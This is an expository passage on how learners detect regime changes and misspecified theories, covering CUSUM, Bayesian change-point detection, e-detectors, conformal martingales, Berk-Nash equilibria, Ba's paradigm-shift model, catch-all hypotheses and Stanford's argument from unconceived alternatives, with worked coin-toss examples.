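So far the learner's predictions have had no effect on what happens next. If they do, a theory's loss on the recorded data may differ from the loss it would have had if the learner had followed it. Suppose the learner and an opponent repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 5. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's previous move.

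A learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Against the moves the opponent actually made, always cooperating would have earned 3 in the first round and 0 after that, so the learner has no regret. But if the learner had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 3 in every round.

A better comparison would use what each theory would have earned if the learner had followed it throughout. No learner can guarantee low regret by this measure in every environment. If the first move is a choice between two doors, and one leads to a payoff of 0 forever, a learner with no information picks that door half the time, and when it does, it can never make up the loss.

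Guarantees for such problems therefore need assumptions about the environment. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments where actions affect later states and rewards change over time. Let T be the number of rounds, J one more than the number of changes, and Δ the total size of the changes. The target rate for dynamic regret is the smaller of √(JT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T. If the rewards change in each of 10,000 rounds but by only 1 in total, the first expression is 10,000 and the second about 560, ignoring constants.

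Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer trained to imitate a suitable algorithm can come close to this rate, given enough training data. They assume that a transformer can approximate the algorithm, and that the algorithm earns nearly the best possible reward while the environment is almost constant. In the example with two doors, no algorithm can satisfy the second assumption.

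## How a learner can detect that its theories have stopped fitting

Low regret does not show that a learner's theories are good, so the learner also has to test them against the data. It can test whether the process has changed or whether any theory in its class fits, and these are separate questions. Suppose the class contains coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.7, and someone swaps the first for the second. The process has changed, but the class still fits. If the coin had a bias of 0.7 all along and the class contains only 0.5 and 0.9, no theory fits even though nothing has changed. After a shift outside the class, the process has changed and no theory fits. Most detection methods address only one of the two questions, and an alarm is easy to misread as an answer to the other.

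### The CUSUM test

A standard method for detecting a change is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It needs the old distribution p and a guess q at the new one:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each observation x, multiply the score by q(x)/p(x).
3. If the score reaches a threshold b, raise the alarm.
4. If the score is below 1, reset it to 1. Then go back to step 2.

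Suppose p is a fair coin and q is a coin with a bias of 0.7. Each 1 multiplies the score by 1.4 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.6. While the coin is fair, the score tends to shrink, but the resets keep it near 1. Once the bias is 0.7, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.119 bits per toss, which is the KL divergence of the new coin from the old one. The resets stop a long quiet period from building up evidence that the test must later overcome. The Bayesian learner with two false coins had no resets, and after a first regime of 2,000 tosses it needed about 430 more to favor the other coin.

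With a threshold of b, the mean time to a false alarm is at least b. After a change, the score has to climb log₂ b bits, so

average delay ≈ log₂ b / D(q‖p).

*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a survey of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, credits Gary Lorden with developing the minimax theory behind this formula in 1971. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal when p and q are known, meaning that no test with the same mean time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay.

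For a threshold of 10,000, log₂ b is 13.3 bits, and the formula gives a delay of about 112 tosses. The table shows the formula's results for three changes from a fair coin, with a test designed for each.

| Mean time between false alarms | Delay, new bias 0.55 | Delay, new bias 0.7 | Delay, strict alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 920 | 56 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 1,840 | 112 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 168 | 20 |

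Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 56 tosses to the detection delay for a coin with a bias of 0.7. The size of the change affects the delay far more.

The guarantee is also conservative. With a threshold of 10,000, the test for a bias of 0.7 gives a false alarm about once in 160,000 tosses. A threshold of about 650 would raise the false alarm rate to once in 10,000 tosses and cut the detection delay to about 70 tosses.

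CUSUM reacts much faster than Gilboa and Samuelson's payoff alarm. The alarm averages over the whole history, and it took about 50,500 periods to detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 40%. A CUSUM test on the learner's record of right and wrong predictions, with 95% as the old rate and 40% as the new one, would take about eight periods.

But the test assumes that the learner's model of the old distribution is correct. If the coin had a bias of 0.65 from the start, the test of 0.5 against 0.7 would raise an alarm after about 230 tosses, although nothing had changed. The test can't distinguish a wrong theory of the old regime from a shift.

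### A coin that starts to alternate

Now suppose the data change from fair coin flips to the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The fair-coin theory gives this sequence the same probability as any other of the same length, so the change does not affect the theory's likelihood. The learner can detect the change only by comparing the fair-coin theory with another theory.

The test built for a bias of 0.7 makes the wrong comparison. Each 0 multiplies its score by 0.6 and each 1 multiplies it by 1.4, so a 0 and a 1 together reduce the score by 16%. The score soon alternates between 0.84 and 1.4, which is never high enough to trigger the alarm.

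CUSUM also works when observations depend on earlier ones, as long as p and q are the probabilities of each symbol given the symbols before it. For example, a test for alternation doubles its score whenever a symbol differs from the one before, and resets whenever a symbol repeats. A fair coin produces 12 changes of symbol in a row about once in 8,200 tosses, and 13 in a row about once in 16,400. To keep false alarms rarer than one in 10,000 tosses, the test should raise an alarm after 13 changes in a row, which agrees with the formula.

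A learner that does not know which change to expect can run many tests at once and average their scores. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that this preserves the guarantee on false alarms. If only one of 1,000 tests responds to the change, its score has to reach 1,000 times the old threshold, which takes 10 more bits of evidence. Detection then takes 10 more symbols for alternation and 84 more tosses for a bias of 0.7. Testing for many changes therefore adds little delay if each change is large, but the learner still has to list them.

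A data-compression method can replace part of the list. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) replaces q with a universal code, a compression scheme that adapts to a broad class of regularities in the data. Alternating data compress well, so such a test can detect alternation even if nobody specified that pattern in advance.

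### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM raises an alarm but makes no predictions. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give a method that does both. It tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change. In each period the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The learner keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates it as follows:

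1. For each run length r, calculate the probability of the new symbol using only the last r symbols.
2. Multiply the weight of r by that probability.
3. Move a fraction H of the result to run length zero, and the rest to r + 1.
4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

H, the hazard, is the learner's prior probability of a change in any period. The learner predicts by taking a weighted average of the predictions for all run lengths. After a clear change, short run lengths gain most of the weight, so the learner stops using the old data without having to declare an alarm. Hamilton's regime-switching model returns to regimes on a fixed list, but here the learner estimates new parameters from scratch for every run.

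Suppose the hazard H is 1 in 10,000 and the learner treats each run as a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A new run starts 13.3 bits behind the current one, the same distance a CUSUM score has to climb. If the new bias is 0.7, the new run must also make up about 3 bits because the learner has to learn that bias. The hazard therefore acts as the threshold, so a learner that expects changes to be rare will detect them late.

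The number of run lengths grows with the data. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) describes Adams and MacKay's remedy of dropping run lengths whose probability has become very small. The model within each run is a more serious limitation. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) notes that the method is parametric and assumes independent, identically distributed data between changes.

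Under this assumption, a learner can miss a shift from fair coin tosses to strict alternation. After a long run of fair tosses, the old run gives each alternating symbol a probability of about ½. A new run predicts the symbols less well because it starts with its probability spread over every possible bias, while the data keep fitting a bias of ½. After 100 alternating symbols, the evidence is about 8 to 1 against a new run having begun at the shift, so the learner has become more confident that the process has not changed.

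### No test looks everywhere

A learner cannot rely on a goodness-of-fit test to detect every departure from its theories. These tests take a single hypothesis and no stated alternative, but Janssen (2000) proved in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests* that each one has real power against only a few kinds of departure.

Take numbers that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They might be too common above ½, or too common near the middle, or bunched into many narrow bands. There are infinitely many such shapes that have nothing in common with each other (mathematically, they are orthogonal directions). Give each departure a size at which the best one-sided test designed for it would detect it half the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Janssen's inequality says that across all the directions, the squares of a test's extra power above 5% add up to at most

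0.05 × 0.95 × (e^K² − 1),

where K measures the size of the departures and is 1.645 here. The total is 0.66. A test with a 30% chance of detecting a departure has extra power of 0.25, whose square is 0.0625. So no test can have a 30% chance against more than ten of the infinitely many directions. The popular Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative frequencies, mainly picks up shifts in the median.

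The departures Janssen considers shrink as the sample grows, so that they always stay hard to detect. General-purpose tests typically detect a departure of fixed size eventually, so the result matters most for small shifts and short regimes, where the learner can't wait for more data. Janssen advises finding out which departures a test detects best, and choosing one that is good at detecting those expected in the problem.

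A test can miss even a large and permanent departure because sequences have so many possible patterns. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) consider whether a sequence of 0s and 1s is exchangeable, meaning that all its reorderings are equally probable. Tosses of a coin are exchangeable whatever its bias. A test against one specific alternative, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1…, can divide the likelihood of the data under that alternative by their likelihood under the best-fitting coin. If the data do alternate this way, a test with a threshold of 10,000 rejects exchangeability at the 14th symbol.

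The main test from Ramdas and colleagues covers every process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, and by their formula it needs 20 symbols. But it misses the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1… Each symbol in this sequence is followed by a 0 half the time and a 1 half the time, so its pairs of neighbouring symbols look like those from a fair coin, and the evidence for a departure shrinks towards zero. A test that looks back two symbols would detect the pattern. Ramdas and colleagues also show how to combine tests that look back one symbol, two symbols and so on without limit.

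Even this combination cannot detect every violation of exchangeability. If the first coin has a different bias from all the later ones, the sequence is not exchangeable, but a single toss can't provide enough evidence to show it.

Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, establishes exactly when new regimes are detectable if observations within each regime are independent. A test can limit its chance of ever giving a false alarm and still be certain to detect every possible new regime eventually if and only if a suitable countable list of events exists. Each event must concern a finite block of observations, and every new regime must make at least one event on the list more probable than any old regime does. To detect any departure from a fair coin, the list needs only "the next toss is 1" and "the next toss is 0".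 With a suitable limit on early false alarms, the same condition determines whether a change is detectable with a delay proportional to the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Detection therefore depends on a countable list, as learning does, but this list can be much cruder than a list of theories.

### Checking a theory against data it would produce

Bayesian statisticians often check a model by asking whether it could plausibly have produced the data. In a posterior predictive check, they draw a theory from the posterior, simulate a data set of the same size, and calculate a statistic from it. They repeat this many times and see whether the same statistic of the real data is unusual compared with the simulated values.

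Suppose a learner believes that its data come from a coin of unknown bias, and it sees 20 symbols that alternate between 0 and 1. A check that counts the 1s finds nothing wrong, since ten is the most typical value. A check that counts changes of symbol finds 19, the most possible. With a uniform prior on the bias, a data set simulated from the fitted model would have that many changes about once in 730,000 tries. The first check could hardly have found a problem, because the learner had already fitted the bias to the number of 1s.

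Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013) that such checks lie outside Bayesian updating, since a posterior only compares theories with one another. Yet good statisticians often conclude that all their theories are wrong and build a new model. Gelman and Shalizi see this as closer to Karl Popper's account of science, in which scientists reject a theory when its consequences conflict with the evidence, than to a gradual accumulation of support. They treat the prior as part of the model, so a check can refute it too.

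John Kruschke replied in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013). He agreed that statisticians need checks to escape their initial set of models, but he thought that rejecting a model without an alternative was inconclusive. In his view, the misfit should prompt the statistician to write down a larger model and evaluate it by Bayesian methods.

For the alternating data, suppose the learner adds the theory "alternate, starting with either symbol" and gives it a prior probability of one in a million. That theory gives the 20 symbols a probability of ½, while the coin of unknown bias gives them about 1 in 3.9 million. Ordinary updating then gives posterior odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of alternation.

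The reply works as an account of how to judge the new theory, but it leaves open where the theory came from. Someone had to think of counting how often the symbol changes, and that idea is already close to the idea of alternation. The prior is also a problem, because a learner who chooses it after seeing the data can get almost any odds.

### Alarms that need no model of the new regime

CUSUM's guarantee on false alarms assumes that the learner knows the old distribution exactly. Shin and colleagues relax this assumption with a score they call an e-detector. The score is like the wealth of a gambler who bets that the process has changed, adds one new dollar in every period, and keeps betting all winnings. While the process has not changed, the bets are fair or worse, so whenever the gambler stops, the expected wealth is at most the expected number of dollars added, which is the expected number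 of periods.

An e-detector is any score that has this property for every stopping rule and every process that counts as "no change". If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 10,000, the expected number of periods before a false alarm is at least 10,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the new regime or the independence of the observations. The choice of bets affects only which changes the gambler profits from, and so how soon the alarm sounds.

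Shin and colleagues tried this on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that played badly in the 2010–11 season. They defined "no change" as an average points difference of −1 or worse, and looked for a rise above +1. They assumed only that no game's difference would exceed 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, the alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

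A detector can have a long mean time to a false alarm and still often raise one early. A rule that sounds an alarm immediately half the time, and otherwise waits 20,000 periods, has a mean of about 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors limit the chance of an early false alarm. With a threshold of 10,000, that chance is at most 1% in the first 100 periods.

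Conformal test martingales need even less knowledge of the old regime, assuming only that the data are exchangeable until the change. The learner ranks each new observation among all those so far, breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, every rank is equally likely, whatever the distribution, so a gambler who bets on particular ranks can't expect to profit. If the gambler starts with one dollar and adds nothing, the chance of ever reaching C dollars is at most 1/C, a result that *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) takes from Jean Ville. After a shift towards larger values, high ranks become common, and a gambler who bets on them makes money.

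This gambler tends to lose money during a long quiet stretch and has to win it back after the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet stretch. They fix this by starting a new bet in every period, so that some bets carry no old losses. In a simulation where the mean of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, this method detected the latest change they tried about 350 times faster. When the bets are learned from the data, the delay approaches the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms, divided by the KL divergence. This matches CUSUM's rate, although the learner knows neither distribution.

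The result holds as false alarms become rarer and the change comes later. An early change is harder to detect by ranks, because the new observations soon outnumber the old ones and are mostly ranked against each other.

The method also assumes that observations within each regime are independent, and its simplest bets fail to detect a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. The 1s fall in the upper half of the ranks and the 0s in the lower half, so over time all ranks are equally common. A gambler who makes the same bet every period therefore wins nothing, while one who bets that high and low ranks will alternate nearly doubles the stake each time.

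Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, found the same contrast in sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, where each symbol repeated the previous one with probability 0.9 or 0.6. The Simple Jumper, a standard conformal martingale, did poorly, while one they built for this specific pattern came close to the best possible score. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, take a broader approach. Their e-detectors cover changes in the probabilities of each symbol given the previous one, with the old and new probabilities both unknown. This includes a switch from fair tosses to alternation, but not a switch to 0, 0, 1, 1.

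### What an alarm tells the learner to do

Some changes require no response. If a coin's bias toward 1 rises from 0.7 to 0.9, a CUSUM test for that change will detect it after about 79 tosses, but a learner rewarded for correct predictions should keep predicting 1.

If the learner needs to respond to a change, it has to decide which data are still relevant, which depends on when the change happened. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) constructs confidence sets for the date of the change without assuming a distribution for either regime. Their coverage is guaranteed only if the alarm was not false. No method can have a stronger guarantee when the mean time to a false alarm is finite, because a late enough change will almost certainly happen after a false alarm has already ended the search.

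A learner that knows when the regime changed must still decide whether to discard the older data. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies regressions in which the new coefficients are roughly the old ones with their signs reversed. A learner that knows this relationship can use the old data to predict the new regime, and does better than one that starts again. A learner has no such relationship to rely on if the new regime is unlike anything in its hypothesis class.

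An alarm is most informative when the test compares named alternatives. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) takes a list of possible new regimes and identifies which one has arrived, which can help locate the cause of a fault. A conformal alarm covers more cases but is less informative, since it shows only that the order of the data matters.

Testing against a named alternative can also mislead a learner. Suppose the fair coin is replaced by the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0 repeated forever. The test for a bias of 0.7 raises an alarm after about 73 symbols. If the learner responds by adopting the 0.7 theory, it will predict 1 every time and be right 75% of the time, although it could have predicted the sequence perfectly. Counting the 1s would suggest only that the bias is nearer 0.75. To find the pattern, the learner would have to examine the order of the symbols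 and have or invent a theory that describes it.

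## When false theories survive, and how new ones are added

A learner that suspects its theory is wrong can look for a replacement. But if its own actions determine which data it sees, it may keep a false theory even with plenty of data and after someone proposes the true one.

### Theories that lead to their own evidence

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, gives the example of an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each period. Effort a costs a(a + 0.5), and his sales are (a + talent) × demand, plus random noise. His true talent is 1 and the true demand is 2, so efforts of 0, 1 and 2 bring average profits of 2, 2.5 and 1, and effort 1 is best.

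Suppose the artist is sure that his talent is 2 and estimates demand from his sales. At effort 1 he sells 4 on average, so he infers that demand is 4/3, which makes effort 0 look best. At effort 0 he sells 2, which lowers his estimate of demand to 1. Effort 0 still looks best, so he stays there, and his false theory now predicts his average sales exactly. Effort 1 would expose the error, because he would sell 4 instead of the 3 he expects. But he expects it to cut his profit from 2 to 1.5, so he doesn't try it.

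Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The learner's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about the results of the actions it takes but may be wrong about the results of any others.

Now suppose the artist is sure that his talent is 0. At effort 1 he sells 4, concludes that demand is 4, and raises his effort to 2. He then sells 6, concludes that demand is 3, and goes back to effort 1. No single level of demand explains both results, so he keeps alternating between the two efforts.

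Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a broader kind of equilibrium that covers such cases. It has two conditions:

1. Every action the learner takes is optimal given its beliefs.
2. The learner believes only in theories with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, averaged over its actions according to how often it takes each one.

Berk's theorem shows that a posterior concentrates on the closest theories. The second condition adapts this result to a learner whose actions affect which theory is closest. A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the divergence is zero. If the noise is normally distributed, the underconfident artist has a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which he chooses effort 1 in 80% of periods and effort 2 in the rest, and believes that demand is 3.5. He expects to sell 3.5 at effort 1 and 7 at effort 2, but he actually sells 4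 and 6 on average.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of players, actions and outcomes are finite, and that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles into one. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) gives a weaker result that holds even if behaviour never settles. It limits the actions that a learner can keep returning to.

### Switching to a rival that fits better

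Esponda and Pouzo's learner never questions its hypothesis class, but Ba's learner does. Ba uses the word "model" for a set of theories with a prior over them, such as "my talent is 2, and demand is 1, 2 or 3". The learner has a current model and one rival, and in each period it does the following:

1. It calculates the likelihood of all the data so far under each model, averaging over the model's theories according to their prior probabilities.
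2. It divides the rival's likelihood by that of the current model. This ratio is called the Bayes factor.
3. If the ratio is above a threshold α, which is greater than 1, it adopts the rival. It goes back if the ratio later falls below 1/α.
4. It takes the best action according to the model it is using.

A Bayesian would instead put probabilities on the two models and average their predictions. Ba finds this implausible for people choosing between worldviews, such as Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy. A high threshold represents a learner that is reluctant to change its mind.

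A model persists against a rival if, with positive probability, the learner eventually stops switching and keeps the model. It is globally robust if, for some prior over its theories, it persists against every possible rival, including the true model. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of Ba's paper, proves in Theorem 1 that a model is globally robust if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner using only that model could settle into.

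Suppose first that the learner keeps taking some action whose results its model predicts wrongly. If the rival model is true, each such result raises the logarithm of the Bayes factor on average, so the factor eventually passes any threshold. For the underconfident artist in equilibrium, with noise of standard deviation 1, the logarithm grows by about 0.29 bits per period. The factor takes about 35 periods to reach a threshold of 1,000 and about 69 to reach a million, so raising the threshold only delays the switch.

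Suppose the model assigns the correct probabilities to the results of the learner's actions. Then no rival can predict them better, and the true theory predicts them equally well. A rival can still get ahead by luck, but by Ville's inequality the chance that its Bayes factor ever reaches α is at most 1/α. If the overconfident artist starts out certain that demand is 1 and uses a threshold of 10, he has at least a 90% chance of never switching, whatever the rival. If the rival is the true theory, the Bayes factor stays at exactly 1, so he always keeps his false theory.

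### The investor who stays out of the market

Ba applies the theorem to an investor who chooses one asset each period and sees only that asset's return. A safe asset pays a known amount. The return on each risky asset depends on a market factor, which the investor is sure he knows, and a factor specific to the asset, which he has to learn.

For example, suppose the safe asset pays 3% and a risky asset's average return is the market factor plus an asset factor between −2% and 2%. The true market factor is 4%, and the best asset's factor is 1%, so it returns 5% on average.

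- An investor who believes that the market factor is 0% thinks that no risky asset can return more than 2%. He buys the safe asset and earns 3%, exactly as he expected. He gets no data about risky assets, so the Bayes factor of any rival that agrees about the safe asset stays at 1 forever.
- An investor who believes that it is 8% thinks that every risky asset returns at least 6%. He invests, earns 5% or less on average, and can't explain the shortfall. Even a rival with a slightly lower market factor will eventually replace his model.
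- An investor who believes that it is 5% can explain the best asset's return by giving it an asset factor of 0%. His model is false, but he can still make the best investment, and the model can survive.

Extreme pessimism therefore lasts, unlike extreme optimism. This result assumes that the investor sees only his own returns, which is unrealistic for shares because anyone can look up their prices. The assumption is more plausible in another case Ba mentions, where a drug company has too low an opinion of a compound to test it.

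The true process in Ba's model never changes, but the same trap can follow a regime shift. Suppose the market factor was 0% during a crisis, so the investor was right to leave, and it then rises to 4% while the safe asset still pays 3%. None of the detection methods in the previous section would raise an alarm except by accident, because the shift doesn't affect the investor's data. To notice it, he would have to buy a risky asset occasionally, even though his theory implies that this would lose money.

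### Why a firm prior helps a false theory

Even if a model has a self-confirming equilibrium, the learner can still switch to a rival model before reaching it. A model persists against every rival only if it assigns a prior probability of at least 1/α to the theories that support such equilibria (Theorem 2).

Suppose the overconfident artist has a threshold of 10 but initially gives only a 5% probability to a demand of 1. A rival model could assume the same talent, put nearly all its prior on a demand of 1, and put the tiny remainder on the truth. If the artist settles at effort 0, the data will rule out his other estimates of demand, and the rival's likelihood will approach 1/0.05 = 20 times that of his own model, so he must eventually switch. He would not have to switch to this rival if he had initially given a demand of 1 a probability of at least 10%.

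The pessimistic investor meets the condition automatically, because every asset factor he considers possible keeps him out of the market. A correct model with many possible parameter values may fail it, because its prior is spread more thinly. Ba concludes that a simple false model can be more robust than a correct one. Raising α lets models survive with vaguer priors, but a model without a suitable equilibrium still can't survive. Ba also argues that anyone who wants to change a person's model should propose the alternative early, before the person's beliefs become entrenched.

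### Small revisions and too many rivals

A learner may never think of the true model, so it matters whether a false one can survive rivals that differ from it only slightly. Ba proves that surviving these close rivals is no easier than surviving every rival. If a model keeps making wrong predictions, shifting all of them slightly towards the true probabilities gives a close rival that fits better. The learner can therefore abandon a false model without thinking of the true one.

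This requires that the learner be free to change any prediction. In another of Ba's examples, a worker's ability is 1 and a teammate's is 3, but the worker believes both are 2. He expects a joint output of 8 and a performance review of 4, but the true averages are 9 and 1. Lowering his estimate of his own ability would explain the reviews better. But he insists he is at least as able as his teammate, so he would also have to lower his estimate of the teammate, which would make the error about output worse. No small revision he allows himself improves the fit, so he can keep a theory that is visibly wrong.

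Considering more rivals brings a different danger, which is that the learner may abandon the true model. Ba's *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025) constructs such a case. Suppose that there are 12 equally likely outcomes, that α is 10, and that the learner starts with the true model and considers 12 rivals, each of which assigns a probability of about 11/12 or more to a different outcome. Whichever outcome occurs first, one rival gave it at least about 11 times the probability that the true model did. That ratio exceeds α, so the learner switches. A learner who ranks theories by fit alone overfits in the same way.

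More data may not correct the mistake. All the rival models overestimate the risk of one costly outcome, so after switching to one of them, the learner pays a small fee for a different action that seems safer. Every model makes the same predictions about that action, so the Bayes factors never change again and the learner pays the fee forever.

The problem goes away if α is larger than the number of rivals. By Ville's result, the chance that any of K rivals ever reaches α is at most K/α, so with 12 rivals and a threshold of 24, the learner has at least a 50% chance of never leaving the true model. No fixed threshold is enough if the number of rivals is unlimited. Combining the 12 rivals into one model with equal prior probabilities also helps, because the first outcome then gives a ratio of at most about 2.

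The results also depend on judging models by how well they fit. *Which misspecifications persist* (2023) instead studies a population in which models spread when they lead to higher payoffs. It finds that a false model can then survive competition from a slightly different one that fits better, if the better-fitting model leads people to worse actions.

### Rejecting a theory without a rival

Ba's learner switches models only when another does better, so it can't respond when all its models are bad. For example, a learner using a fair-coin model keeps it even if the tosses change from random to strictly alternating between heads and tails. A rival model with a bias of 0.7 fits the alternating tosses even worse, so it falls further behind, as in the CUSUM test.

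In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa, in *Learning and Model Validation* (2015), study an agent that tests its current model against the data. If the model fails a statistical test, the agent picks another from a fixed list. If the test examined the order of the symbols, the agent would reject the fair coin without comparing it to a rival. But if its list contained only coins, every replacement would fail too. The overconfident artist's theory would pass such a test because it predicts his sales correctly. As Ba explains, the model that dominates in Cho and Kasa's setting depends on how fast learning converges to a self-confirming equilibrium.

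Pietro Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012) describes an agent that follows Bayes' rule until something happens that it considered very improbable. The agent then reconsiders its prior. It multiplies the plausibility it assigns to each possible prior by the probability that prior gave to the surprising event, and adopts the prior with the highest result, which may be the one it already had.

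Ba's learner would not necessarily react to the same event, because an outcome can be improbable under the rival too. Any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If Ortoleva's agent reconsiders after events with a probability below 1 in 1,000, it will reconsider after any report of ten tosses. If it sees the tosses one at a time and judges each separately, it won't reconsider even when heads and tails alternate ten times in a row. A low probability is therefore a poor reason to reconsider unless the learner has chosen in advance which events to watch for.

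All three agents choose replacements from possibilities they already have. After a shift outside the class, that may not be enough.

### None of the above

A learner can allow for the possibility that its list of theories is incomplete by adding the hypothesis that none of them is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. It ensures that the probabilities add up to one without requiring the learner to assume that the list is complete.

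The difficulty comes when the learner tries to update. If C is the catch-all, Bayes' rule for a theory T₁ is

P(T₁ | data) = P(T₁) P(data | T₁) / [Σ P(Tᵢ) P(data | Tᵢ) + P(C) P(data | C)].

Each named theory gives the data a definite probability, but P(data | C) is an average over theories that nobody has formulated. The last term, and therefore the result, has no definite value.

Suppose the learner gives a prior probability of 45% to a fair coin, 45% to a coin with a bias of 0.7 and 10% to the catch-all, and then sees 0101010101. The catch-all's posterior probability depends on the probability it gives this sequence. The posterior would be 0 if that probability were 0, 14% if it were the same as the fair coin's, and 99% if it were 1. The learner has no basis for choosing that probability, although the data look like good evidence for the catch-all.

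The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the named theories, because the catch-all cancels out of their ratio. Here the data favour the fair coin over the biased one by 2.4 to 1. This comparison is well defined, but it can't show the learner that both theories are bad.

### Making room for a new theory

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn address this problem in *New theory about old evidence* (2016) with an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. They keep the catch-all but give it no definite likelihood. In one version, its prior and likelihood stay in the formulas as unknown quantities. In another, the learner leaves out the catch-all and states probabilities only on the assumption that one of the named theories is true.

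When someone proposes a new theory, the learner splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. The old theories keep their probabilities relative to one another. The learner then works out how probable the new theory makes the data seen so far.

Suppose someone now suggests to the learner above that the symbols alternate, starting with 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner moves 1% from the catch-all to this theory. The posteriors below assume that one of the named theories is true.

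| Theory | Prior | Probability of 0101010101 | Posterior before the proposal | Posterior after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 45% | 1 in 1,024 | 71% | 8% |
| Coin with bias 0.7 | 45% | 1 in 2,449 | 29% | 3% |
| Alternation | 1% | 1 in 2 | – | 89% |
| Catch-all | 10%, then 9% | Undefined | – | – |

The probabilities of the two coin theories are still in the ratio 2.4 to 1, but the new theory has overtaken both because of data that arrived before anyone thought of it. An ordinary Bayesian learner can't raise the probability of a theory that was never in its prior.

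As with Kruschke's enlarged model, the answer depends on the new theory's prior, which the rule doesn't specify. A prior of one in a million instead of 1% would give alternation a posterior of only 0.08%. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman considered a similar proposal in which each new theory takes some of the catch-all's probability. If the catch-all started with a small probability, theories proposed later can have only very small priors, however good they are.

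Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) is an economics paper about a person who discovers new possible events. The person gives the new events some probability and reduces the probabilities of all the old ones in the same proportion. Suppose an investor thinks a government has a 70% chance of repaying a bond on time, a 10% chance of repaying late and a 20% chance of defaulting. She then realises that it could repay in newly printed money that has lost much of its value, and gives this a 10% chance. The old probabilities fall to 63%, 9% and 18%.

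The name comes from reversing an ordinary Bayesian update. If she later ruled out the new possibility, updating would divide the other three probabilities by 0.9 and return them to 70%, 10% and 20%. Adding the possibility reverses this by multiplying the three probabilities by 0.9. As in open-minded Bayesianism, the rule doesn't determine the new possibility's 10%.

Keeping the old proportions is not always sensible. A government that can print money has less reason to default, so the investor might reasonably take the whole 10% from default and leave the other two probabilities alone. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that reverse Bayesianism is therefore not a general requirement of rationality. A new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. The same objection applies to new theories, since a new theory that explains why an old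 one worked may change how plausible the old one seems compared with the others.

Both rules apply only after the learner has become aware of something new, and it may get no hint that anything is missing. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, describe an investor who believes that a firm might pay a dividend of $4, but who would pay no more than $1 for a share after a report of low mid-year profits. She doesn't realise that profits can be low because the firm is expanding, which would make the $4 dividend likely, so she treats the report as ordinary bad news. She can't detect this gap in her understanding, though an analyst who understood the business could infer it from the prices she is willing to pay.

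### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

Science might seem to be an exception, because thousands of people look for alternatives to its main theories. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that it is not. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists often support their most fundamental theories by ruling out the alternatives they can think of.
2. This method is reliable only if the true theory is likely to be among those alternatives.
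3. In the past, scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of their time about equally well and that later scientists accepted.
4. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of all the serious alternatives.
5. So there are probably serious alternatives to today's fundamental theories that nobody has conceived of, and we should not believe those theories merely because they beat their known rivals.

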